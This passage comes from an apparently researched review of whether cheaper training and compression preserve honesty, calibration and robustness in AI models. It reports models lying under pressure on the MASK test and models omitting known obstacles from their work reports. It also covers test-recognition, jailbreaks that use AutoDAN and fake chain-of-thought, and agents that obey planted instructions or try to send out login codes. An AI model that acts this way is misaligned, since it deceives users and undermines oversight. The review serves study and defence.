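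Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that these choices shape a model's values. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as admitting a costly mistake and falsifying a financial report. Models that placed a higher value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK.

### The test on newer models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) repeated the experiment with 18 models, testing three of them both with and without extended thinking. The lab scored only the cases in which a model had a clear belief and gave a clear answer under pressure, so evasion no longer raised the score.

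| Model | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 51.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 52.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 77.2% |
| o4-mini | 79.5% | 76.2% |
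| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 93.5% | 85.4% |

As model size increased, honesty fell in the Qwen2.5 family, rose in Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in Qwen3. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and honesty is 20% over all 21 configurations and −29% for the open-weight models alone. Neither is distinguishable from zero with so few models, so the replication does not support a general rule that more capable models lie more.

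The same data also test the idea that obedience leads to lying. Shanghai AI Lab measured how well each model follows instructions, and the better followers were, if anything, slightly more honest (a correlation of 26%). That measure mostly covers simple, checkable instructions, such as using a certain format, so it is weak evidence about role-playing. The lab also argues that models that follow instructions well are easier to talk into deliberately underperforming on a test. But in its own data, the better followers missed the low scores they were told to aim for by slightly more (a correlation of only 12%).

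Honesty differs much more between developers, and between one developer's successive models, than size can explain. o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had almost the same accuracy as GPT-4o but was honest 79.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was 19 points more honest but only 5 points more accurate. A change that large in three months is much easier to explain by different post-training than by more efficient pretraining. Extended thinking had no consistent effect, lowering honesty by 5 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raising it by 7 in Qwen3 32B.

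Scores from different runs of MASK are not interchangeable. Under Shanghai AI Lab's scoring method, Llama 3.1 405B was honest in 44% of the clear cases in the original results and 71% in the replication. The choice of judge may also matter. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), for example, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini as the judge to save money.

### Cheap and expensive models side by side

Comparing a developer's cheaper model with its more expensive one comes closer to isolating the effect of compute, because the two usually share much of their training recipe. In the original MASK results, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o lied almost equally often, at 45.3% and 44.5%. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a social game, reran MASK on 12 models and found that GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini both scored high on honesty. OpenAI seems to have made both its larger and smaller models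 considerably more honest between the two generations.

An open-weight model shows the same pattern. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's coding model scored around 45% for honesty on MASK, similar to most of the models it was compared with. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. It has fewer than a third as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B and uses only a fraction of them for each token.

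Developers' documents on their recent models mostly describe alignment in general, which includes honesty. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that Haiku, the smallest model in its family, compares favorably with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on many alignment measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the alignment of these cheaper models to training methods similar to those used for the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Although the companies are describing their own products, their accounts agree with the outside tests that a smaller model can receive the same honesty training as a larger one.

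The largest models are not necessarily the least honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this highly capable model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. However, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes calibration and not guessing, so part of the improvement may come from the model knowing more.

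### What honesty training adds

Asking the model to be honest is the intervention that takes the least compute. Ren and colleagues put a two-sentence instruction to be "honest and truthful" before each pressure prompt, which raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. This requires no training and only a few extra tokens per question.

They also tried changing the models themselves. Their method compares a model's internal activity when it is prompted to be honest and when it is prompted to be dishonest, then trains a small set of added weights to move the activity in the honest direction. Honesty rose by 6.6 points in the smaller model and 13.1 points in the larger one, but both still lied under pressure. Training so few weights should take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

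Later work achieved more with steering, a related technique that adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three versions of the technique raised the MASK honesty of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for known facts and facts given in the prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics, which differed more from the material used to develop the technique.

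OpenAI's newest models show that honesty can also decline from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for "blocker deception", which checks whether a model admits that something stopped it from doing its work. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. According to OpenAI's announcement of the models, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. Instructions that the company added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

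MASK would miss a silently skipped step unless the model also made a false statement about the proposition being tested. Yet the omission can harm someone who relies on the agent's report as much as a lie would. The problem affected both the expensive Astra and the cheaper Sol, which suggests that it came from something in their shared training rather than from their size.

High scores are also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and a model that recognizes a test may be more honest during it than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz argues that as tests become more misleading in this way, an unchanged score means developers are doing worse.

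### Why there is no rate at fixed honesty

Nearly all of these results compare models at a single point in time. Calculating a carry-over ratio requires figures for the compute needed in different years to reach the same honesty and accuracy on the same version of the test. Llama 3.1 405B provides a usable baseline in Shanghai AI Lab's run, with 70.6% honesty and 68.8% accuracy. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies around 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 later exceeded both scores, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their training compute. The high score of gpt-oss-120b comes from a different run.

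Steering may let a smaller model match a larger one on honesty and accuracy with less training compute. In the original MASK results, Llama 3.1 405B scored 72.0% on honesty and 72.1% on accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 75.6%, and with steering its honesty reached 81.2%. If steering leaves its accuracy intact, the smaller model exceeds both of the larger model's scores with about a sixth of the training compute. The comparison is rough but reasonable, because the two studies found similar honesty scores for the unsteered 70B model, 55.1% and 53.6%.

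That sixfold saving still isn't a yearly rate. Both Llama models date from 2024, and similar ways of adjusting a model's internal activity already existed then, so a developer could perhaps have reached the same honesty with the smaller model right away. Few developers had tried to train for honesty by 2024, so the least compute needed for it may have been far below what any model of that year suggests. Any fall in compute measured from those models would reflect both more efficient training and developers starting to train for honesty.

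## What cost-saving methods do to models of equal accuracy

Models from different developers and years differ in too many ways to show which difference made one less honest or easier to attack. To narrow this down, researchers run controlled experiments in which they apply one cost-saving method, match the cheaper model's accuracy to that of a more expensive one, and test both for another property, such as robustness. If the cheaper model does worse, the saving does not fully carry over to that property.

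Quantization and pruning reduce the resources needed to run a finished model. They don't change its training compute, so they don't change the carry-over ratio. They still matter here because the copies people run on phones and laptops are usually compressed.

### Fewer images and borrowed models

In data selection, a developer scores each example by how much it helps the model and trains only on the best ones. A developer can also reuse a pre-trained model, which is a network already trained on a large general collection of data, by training it a little more on the task at hand. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far fewer examples of the task than training from scratch.

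Liu, Sakuma and colleagues tested both methods on image classifiers in *No Free Efficiency* (2026). To test data selection, they ranked images by Shapley value, an estimate of how much each image adds to accuracy. They trained one network on the highest-ranked images and another on a larger number of the lowest-ranked, choosing the numbers so that both networks were equally accurate. To test reuse, they fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet and compared it with one trained from scratch on more images from the same task.

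They attacked every network with 40 small PGD steps, within the usual limit on pixel changes, and counted the steps after which the image was still classified correctly. The table lists the more efficient network first in each pair. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and PubFig83 contains celebrity faces.

| Comparison | Training images | Accuracy | Attack steps withstood | Calibration error (ECE) |
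|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection, CIFAR-10 | 1,180 / 5,000 | 48.0% / 48.1% | 1.33 / 3.85 | 0.430 / 0.382 |
| Data selection, TinyImageNet | 12,000 / 50,000 | 36.2% / 36.1% | 10.46 / 20.89 | 0.384 / 0.336 |
| Data selection, PubFig83 | 1,950 / 4,000 | 44.3% / 44.0% | 1.30 / 2.34 | 0.299 / 0.208 |
| Pre-trained, CIFAR-10 | 1,850 / 4,000 | 67.9% / 67.7% | 1.00 / 3.58 | 0.232 / 0.219 |
| Pre-trained, TinyImageNet | 4,700 / 20,000 | 34.9% / 34.9% | 3.64 / 14.03 | 0.251 / 0.317 |
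| Pre-trained, PubFig83 | 2,800 / 3,680 | 34.8% / 35.2% | 0.41 / 1.83 | 0.384 / 0.350 |

The more efficient network withstood fewer steps in every pair, and its calibration was worse in all but one. Liu and colleagues conclude that greater efficiency usually has drawbacks, but their results support a narrower claim.

The data-selection test removed an extreme amount of data. Its two CIFAR-10 networks used 2% and 10% of the available images and were right less than half the time, whereas a network trained on all 49,000 images reached 94.8% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues kept the best 40,000 images, accuracy was 93.4%, the network withstood 17.60 attack steps compared with 18.60 for the full data, and calibration error was 0.042 compared with 0.033. On TinyImageNet, the best 80,000 of 99,000 images gave slightly higher accuracy than the full set (60.2% and 59.8%) but withstood 34.85 steps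 instead of 36.93. Removing about a fifth of the data therefore reduced the number of attack steps withstood by about 6%, which is only slightly more than the usual variation between training runs.

The baseline is also odd, because no developer would choose to train on the least useful images. The two networks' training sets differ in both the number and the kind of images, and a random subset would have helped to separate the two effects. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) used a more thorough design for language tasks. It trained each kind of model on random subsets of many sizes and interpolated between the results, which allows comparisons at any accuracy.

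The pre-trained networks save compute only if their pre-training is left out of the count. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, so the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network took far more total compute, as defined for the carry-over ratio, than the one trained from scratch on 4,000 images. Its fragility can't come from a lack of compute, though it may come from having seen so few images of the task. Pre-training does save compute when thousands of people reuse the same public network, because each user's share of it becomes small.

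Pre-training reduced calibration error on TinyImageNet from 0.317 to 0.251. Liu and colleagues point out that TinyImageNet overlaps with ImageNet, so the network had already learned from similar pictures.

### Simplified reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a base model on example conversations before reinforcement learning, during which they may penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. "Zero RL" methods drop both the example conversations and the penalty, and reward the base model for right answers.

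Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a conventionally trained mathematics model, with SimpleRL and PRIME, which they class as zero RL models. They attacked each model with AutoDAN, which evolves an initial set of jailbreak prompts for up to 100 rounds.

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Calibration error, GSM8K | Requests jailbroken | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95.4% | 0.038 | 91.9% | 4.32 |
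| SimpleRL | 93.4% | 0.090 | 100.0% | 0.53 |
| PRIME | 89.7% | 0.107 | 99.0% | 0.41 |

The jailbreak results are weak evidence that efficiency reduces robustness, since the conventional model already complied with 92% of the requests. At 32 billion parameters the figures were even closer, at 98% and 100%. The simplified models were jailbroken faster, often by one of the starting prompts, but they had skipped the training in which a model ordinarily learns to refuse. In Tulu 3, training on example conversations alone made template attacks almost six times as expensive. SimpleRL and PRIME therefore omitted alignment work as well as saving compute, and a developer could restore some of that work and keep the rest of the saving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole training pipelines and did not isolate the effect of any one step.

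The calibration gap comes partly from lower accuracy. If an overconfident model's accuracy falls by 5.7 percentage points while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error rises by 0.057. That would explain most of PRIME's increase of 0.070, and the same reasoning explains over a third of SimpleRL's. SimpleRL's full name, Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, also suggests that its developers started from the general Qwen2.5 model, although according to the paper all three models share the mathematics base.

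### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities or the text of a larger one (the teacher). The student can lose its refusals even if nothing in the training data is harmful. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled harmless tasks into safety-trained students. They became better at the tasks but also more willing to help with harmful requests, and the template wrapped around each training prompt made this loss of safety worse. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that safety was systematically weaker in models distilled for reasoning, including those distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusals in one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, depended on the opening sentence of its reasoning. The paper suggests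 that a student may copy the form of its teacher's reasoning without its function.

Other properties changed in different directions. The distilled reasoning models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) declined to answer only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, so they mostly guessed. But in one test where an attacker tried to extract private information, they leaked it 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-trained models.

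Distilling the teacher's refusals can make a small model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three small models became easier to jailbreak after this training. When the training used only simple refusals, jailbreak success fell by 1.7 and 6.7 points in two of the models but still rose by 7.0 points in the third. All three also got worse at mathematics. *ThinkSafe* (2026) avoided damaging reasoning by having each model write its own safety examples. Examples written by a different model sometimes improved safety too, but they consistently damaged reasoning.

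A distilled student model inherits its teacher's calibration, including its errors, because the usual training objective rewards the student for matching the teacher's probabilities whether or not they are justified. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher was on average 74.5% confident and 44.7% accurate on a multiple-choice test, and its student was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A second student was trained instead on the probabilities from a small classifier, which had itself been trained on the teacher's internal state. This student was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 21 points to 6 and accuracy rose slightly.

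A developer can also correct the teacher's calibration before distilling it. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) does this with temperature scaling, which takes almost no compute. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of well-calibrated teachers have lower calibration error when the test data differ from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that researchers have still done little to test whether calibration survives distillation in agents that act over many steps. A student makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it ends up in situations that the teacher's confidence was never fitted to.

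One result across several properties is favorable. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen2.5 7B into the 3-billion-parameter version, whose average score for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness rose from 54.9% to 56.5%. The teacher scored only 55.2%, so the gain may come from the extra training rather than from what the teacher passed on.

### Quantization and pruning

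Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original. Pruning sets to zero the weights that seem to matter least, often half of the total.

An early comparison favored quantization over pruning. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested three language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. The 4-bit copies were as trustworthy as the originals, but 3-bit copies and pruned copies, with half their weights removed, were significantly less so, a loss that ordinary benchmarks did not reveal. Lin and colleagues later found a similar pattern in robustness. Pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 71.6% to between 47.3% and 61.0%, depending on the method, while 4-bit quantization changed Qwen2.5 7B's score by about one point. But they did not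 match the pruned models to the originals on accuracy, and one of their robustness tests, AdvGLUE, tracks general capability, so their result may only mean that pruning makes a model worse at everything.

More recent studies of refusals in 4-bit copies have conflicting results. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used GPTQ or AWQ, popular methods that choose the rounded values with the help of sample text. None of the ten used 5- to 8-bit formats, in which refusal rates moved by less than 3 points. The study measured quality by similarity to reference answers, not by accuracy. In the worst case the similarity score rose by 8 points, which rounding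 errors should not cause, so the score may reflect a change in style.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found a much smaller effect in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Searching for typical refusal phrases, they found that refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After correcting the search's errors using human annotations, they estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points.

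Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, explains part of the disagreement. Quantizing Llama 3.2 3B with a common default format reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Quantizing Qwen2.5 3B had the opposite effect in a different test, in which Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

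To find out whether any disturbance of the same size would do this, Kaya made copies with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced by random noise. On average these copies behaved almost like the originals. Reversing the sign of every rounding error pushed behavior the other way, and doubling the errors roughly doubled the effect. The change in refusals therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a particular file, which explains how the same model can give such different results:

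| Model | 4-bit format | Prompts | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Harmful requests | 68 points fewer refusals | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | Harmful requests | No significant change | Abbas and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Harmful requests | 23 points fewer refusals | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Jailbreaks | No significant change | Kaya |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLX default | Jailbreaks | 10 points less compliance | Kaya |
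| Llama 3.2 3B | Q4_K_M | Jailbreaks | No significant change | Kaya |

Quantization mostly preserves calibration. Abbas and colleagues measured 80 changes in calibration error at 4 and 8 bits. Eleven were distinguishable from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and six of those 11 were improvements. The largest increase in error, 0.154, came from a 135-million-parameter model on yes-or-no questions that it answered barely better than chance. Quantization had cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%. Once Abbas and colleagues removed that shift, the model's calibration error was slightly lower than before quantization.

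Developers can also protect refusals while compressing a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) chooses the rounded values so that the compressed copy stays close to the safety-trained model and away from the base model it came from. At 4 bits, this preserved safety with negligible loss of accuracy. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that training reasoning models to think in fewer tokens usually harmed safety, resistance to hallucination or some other aspect of trustworthiness, but one training method kept the model close to the original on every aspect tested.

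### Why equal accuracy can hide a loss

Accuracy is an average, so it depends mostly on common inputs. Suppose 10 questions in a test of 1,000 are unusual. If the original model gets 8 of them right and a more efficient one gets 2, this lowers the efficient model's overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The two models will still have equal accuracy if the efficient one gets 6 more of the other 990 questions right than the original does.

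Data selection can produce this kind of loss directly. Liu and colleagues explain that the highest-ranked images are easy, typical examples of their class, so a network trained only on them never has to learn the unusual ones. On TinyImageNet, they found that the internal features of the network trained on the highest-ranked images effectively varied in 75 independent directions, compared with 265 for its equally accurate counterpart. This explanation does not cover the pre-trained networks, which were easier to attack than networks trained from scratch even though their features varied in more directions.

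New correct answers can also offset a model's new errors, leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several responses. Quantizing one model to 4 bits changed its accuracy only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Across all the models and formats, between 1% and 12% of decisions changed.

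The changed decisions were mostly close calls. Let m be the margin, meaning the difference between the scores of two answers, and let σ be the typical size of the error that quantization adds to it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

P(decision changes) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of one σ changes 16% of the time, one with a margin of two σ changes 2.3% of the time, and one with a margin of three σ almost never does. In the models that output a single score, at least 89% of the changes occurred at margins below two σ. The share of decisions in that range fell from 25% in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 7% in the largest (8 billion), so a small model has more to lose from the same compression. The formula overestimated the number of changes in every one of these models, typically by 20% to 45%. In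 one chat model that served as a judge it erred the other way, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would change when 37.6% did.

Safety tests contain many close calls, because a jailbreak works by bringing a harmful request near the line between refusing and complying. In the test where Kaya started the model's reply, even 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as the originals do, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. An attacker who can retry needs only the changes from refusal to compliance. Unfamiliar inputs also tend to be closer calls. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a small decision-making model had a margin below one on 4% of familiar items and 59% of items from public test sets.

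Improved and worsened decisions need not cancel out when someone chooses inputs to mislead the model. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models mathematics problems with one right solution and three wrong but persuasive ones. With one 4-bit format, 146 decisions changed for the worse and 54 for the better. With another format and model family, more decisions improved than worsened.

Another explanation is sharpness, meaning how much a model's loss rises under the most damaging small change to its weights. In every matched pair that Liu and colleagues tested, the model made with the cost-saving method was sharper. But sharpness doesn't track fragility closely. On TinyImageNet, data selection raised sharpness by only 9% but halved the number of attack steps the network withstood. A face-recognition network trained on the best 3,000 images was less sharp than one trained on all 6,970, yet it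 withstood only 1.27 attack steps, compared with 3.32 for the network trained on the full set. The weak relationship is unsurprising, because an attacker changes the input rather than the weights.

The pattern is clearer for compression, which does change the weights. When Liu and colleagues removed half the weights from the two CIFAR-10 networks with 48% accuracy, the one trained on many images lost 3.2 points and the one trained on few lost 13.9. Quantizing the mathematics models to 4 bits lowered the conventional model's average score by 0.1 points, SimpleRL's by 2.1 and PRIME's by 5.9. A developer who saves on training may therefore be able to save less by compressing the model afterwards.

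## Whether cheaper training spreads unsafe models

Lower training costs could also let more developers build capable models, including developers who do little to protect them. The argument that this will spread unsafe models has four premises:

1. The compute needed for a given dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, falls every year.
2. The compute needed for a fixed level of protection falls more slowly.
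3. Developers of cheap models don't pay the difference.
4. A model that has the capability without the protection does harm.

The argument depends mostly on whether developers choose to pay for protection, which here means any of the properties covered so far, from resistance to attack to honesty. If they don't, their models will lack it however cheap it has become, so cheaper training could spread unsafe models even at a carry-over ratio of 1. If they always do, a low ratio makes safe models expensive but doesn't make cheap models unsafe.

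### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They divide the consequences of this fall, which reflects both better methods and cheaper hardware, into an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the largest developers too.

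Suppose the leading developer uses 100 times as much compute as a smaller one, and both have the same methods. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, the smaller developer reaches it

ln(100) / ln(g)

years after the leader. The delay is 4.2 years if g is 3 and 1.1 years if g is 60. By then the leader can train something that would once have taken 100 times its budget, so its compute advantage is as large as before.

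A low carry-over ratio, r, adds a period in which the smaller developer has enough compute for the capability but not for the protection. If the leader's compute was just enough for both, the smaller developer will have enough for both after ln(100) / (r × ln(g)) years. With g = 3 and r = 1/3, that takes 12.6 years, which is 8.4 years after it could first build the unprotected model. If the compute needed for protection never falls, a developer whose whole compute budget is smaller than that amount can never train a protected model from scratch.

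Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models. Those developers then have time to test for the capability, warn governments and build defenses, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The lead may be longer than the formula implies, because large developers also increase their spending and keep some of their methods private. Some methods also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these methods compute-dependent, and small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest such methods account for most of the past gain.

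But the leader's advantage may not last. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compares a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. The gap in loss between their models widens at first and later shrinks, because extra compute has diminishing returns. Under the scaling law for language models, 100 times the compute roughly halves the reducible loss. If the smaller developer's reducible loss is 0.4 and the leader's is 0.2, a 100-fold efficiency gain for both lowers these to 0.2 and 0.1, which shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.1.

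According to the brief, a small gap in loss can still matter when models compete directly. But having the better model may not help a defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

### How far open-weight models lag

The access effect concerns developers who train their own models, but most people who use a capable model never train one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models fit in about a terabyte. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people pay only to run the model. The open-weight lag, the time between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability, is therefore a better guide than training cost to how fast capabilities spread.

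In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

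The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found longer lags in overall ability. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of many benchmarks.

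| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
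| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use advertised prices, which may not reflect the actual cost of computing.

This evidence does not show that small developers are now training dangerous models cheaply. Z.ai is a large company, with a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Efficiency gains may help companies like it stay close to the frontier with less compute, but others get the capability only because the company chooses to release the weights.

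### Whether protection falls behind

The evidence that protection gets cheaper more slowly is strongest for knowledge of rare facts, because the number of parameters needed to store them has barely fallen. A cheap model also has to resist attacks developed against expensive ones. CAISI reports that in the late-2025 hijacking competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. An attacker who has beaten a leading model can therefore often reuse the attack on a cheaper one.

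Other results contradict the premise. The cost of training image classifiers to about 45% robust accuracy fell roughly as fast as the cost of ordinary accuracy, and a developer can correct a small model's overconfidence on familiar questions in minutes. Protection can also improve quickly when a company works on it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is one kind of attack, and GPT-Red, the automated attacker behind the improvement, took a very large amount of compute to train, so the result doesn't show that protection is rapidly getting cheaper.

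### CAISI's tests of cheap models

The clearest case of a capable but weakly protected model comes from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on US frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports one hijacking test in which DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models.

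However, CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's flagship at the time. On its face, GPT-5 mini is a good counterexample to the idea that cheap models lack safeguards.

The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because CAISI's announcement gives the security results only as averages over US models, with no separate score for GPT-5 mini. Later figures suggest that the model was only moderately secure. Wizwand's *Instruction Hierarchy Robustness on Human Red-teaming IH-Challenge*, a listing of benchmark results, covers a test in which people tried to make GPT-5 mini break higher-priority instructions:

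| Version | Average attempts per task | Success rate | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With further training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With further training and a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The further training teaches the model which instructions take priority, so that it ignores commands planted in a web page or file. OpenAI reports that the training did not make the model less helpful. A small model can therefore be both useful and much harder to attack, but GPT-5 mini did not have this protection before the further training. No published results compare GPT-5 mini and a DeepSeek model on the same security test.

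The 35% difference is also in the cost of running the models, which doesn't indicate how much compute went into training them. OpenAI could probably reuse safety data and methods from its larger models in GPT-5 mini. A company that builds only a cheap model has no larger model to draw on, so protecting its model may cost more even if it is the same size as GPT-5 mini.

CAISI's role is also a reason for some caution. The US government directed it to evaluate "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary used the 2025 results to promote American models. Its later assessments are more mixed, and some favor the Chinese models.

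| Open-weight model | Assessed | Resistance to hijacking | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times as likely to obey planted instructions as US frontier models | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No public attack worked | Refused most malicious cyber requests but none of 10 exploit-development tasks |
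| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No result | Did not stop offensive cyber tasks |

The cost advantage had reversed by May 2026. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model of similar price and ability, and found the DeepSeek model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. The evaluation covered only capability and cost.

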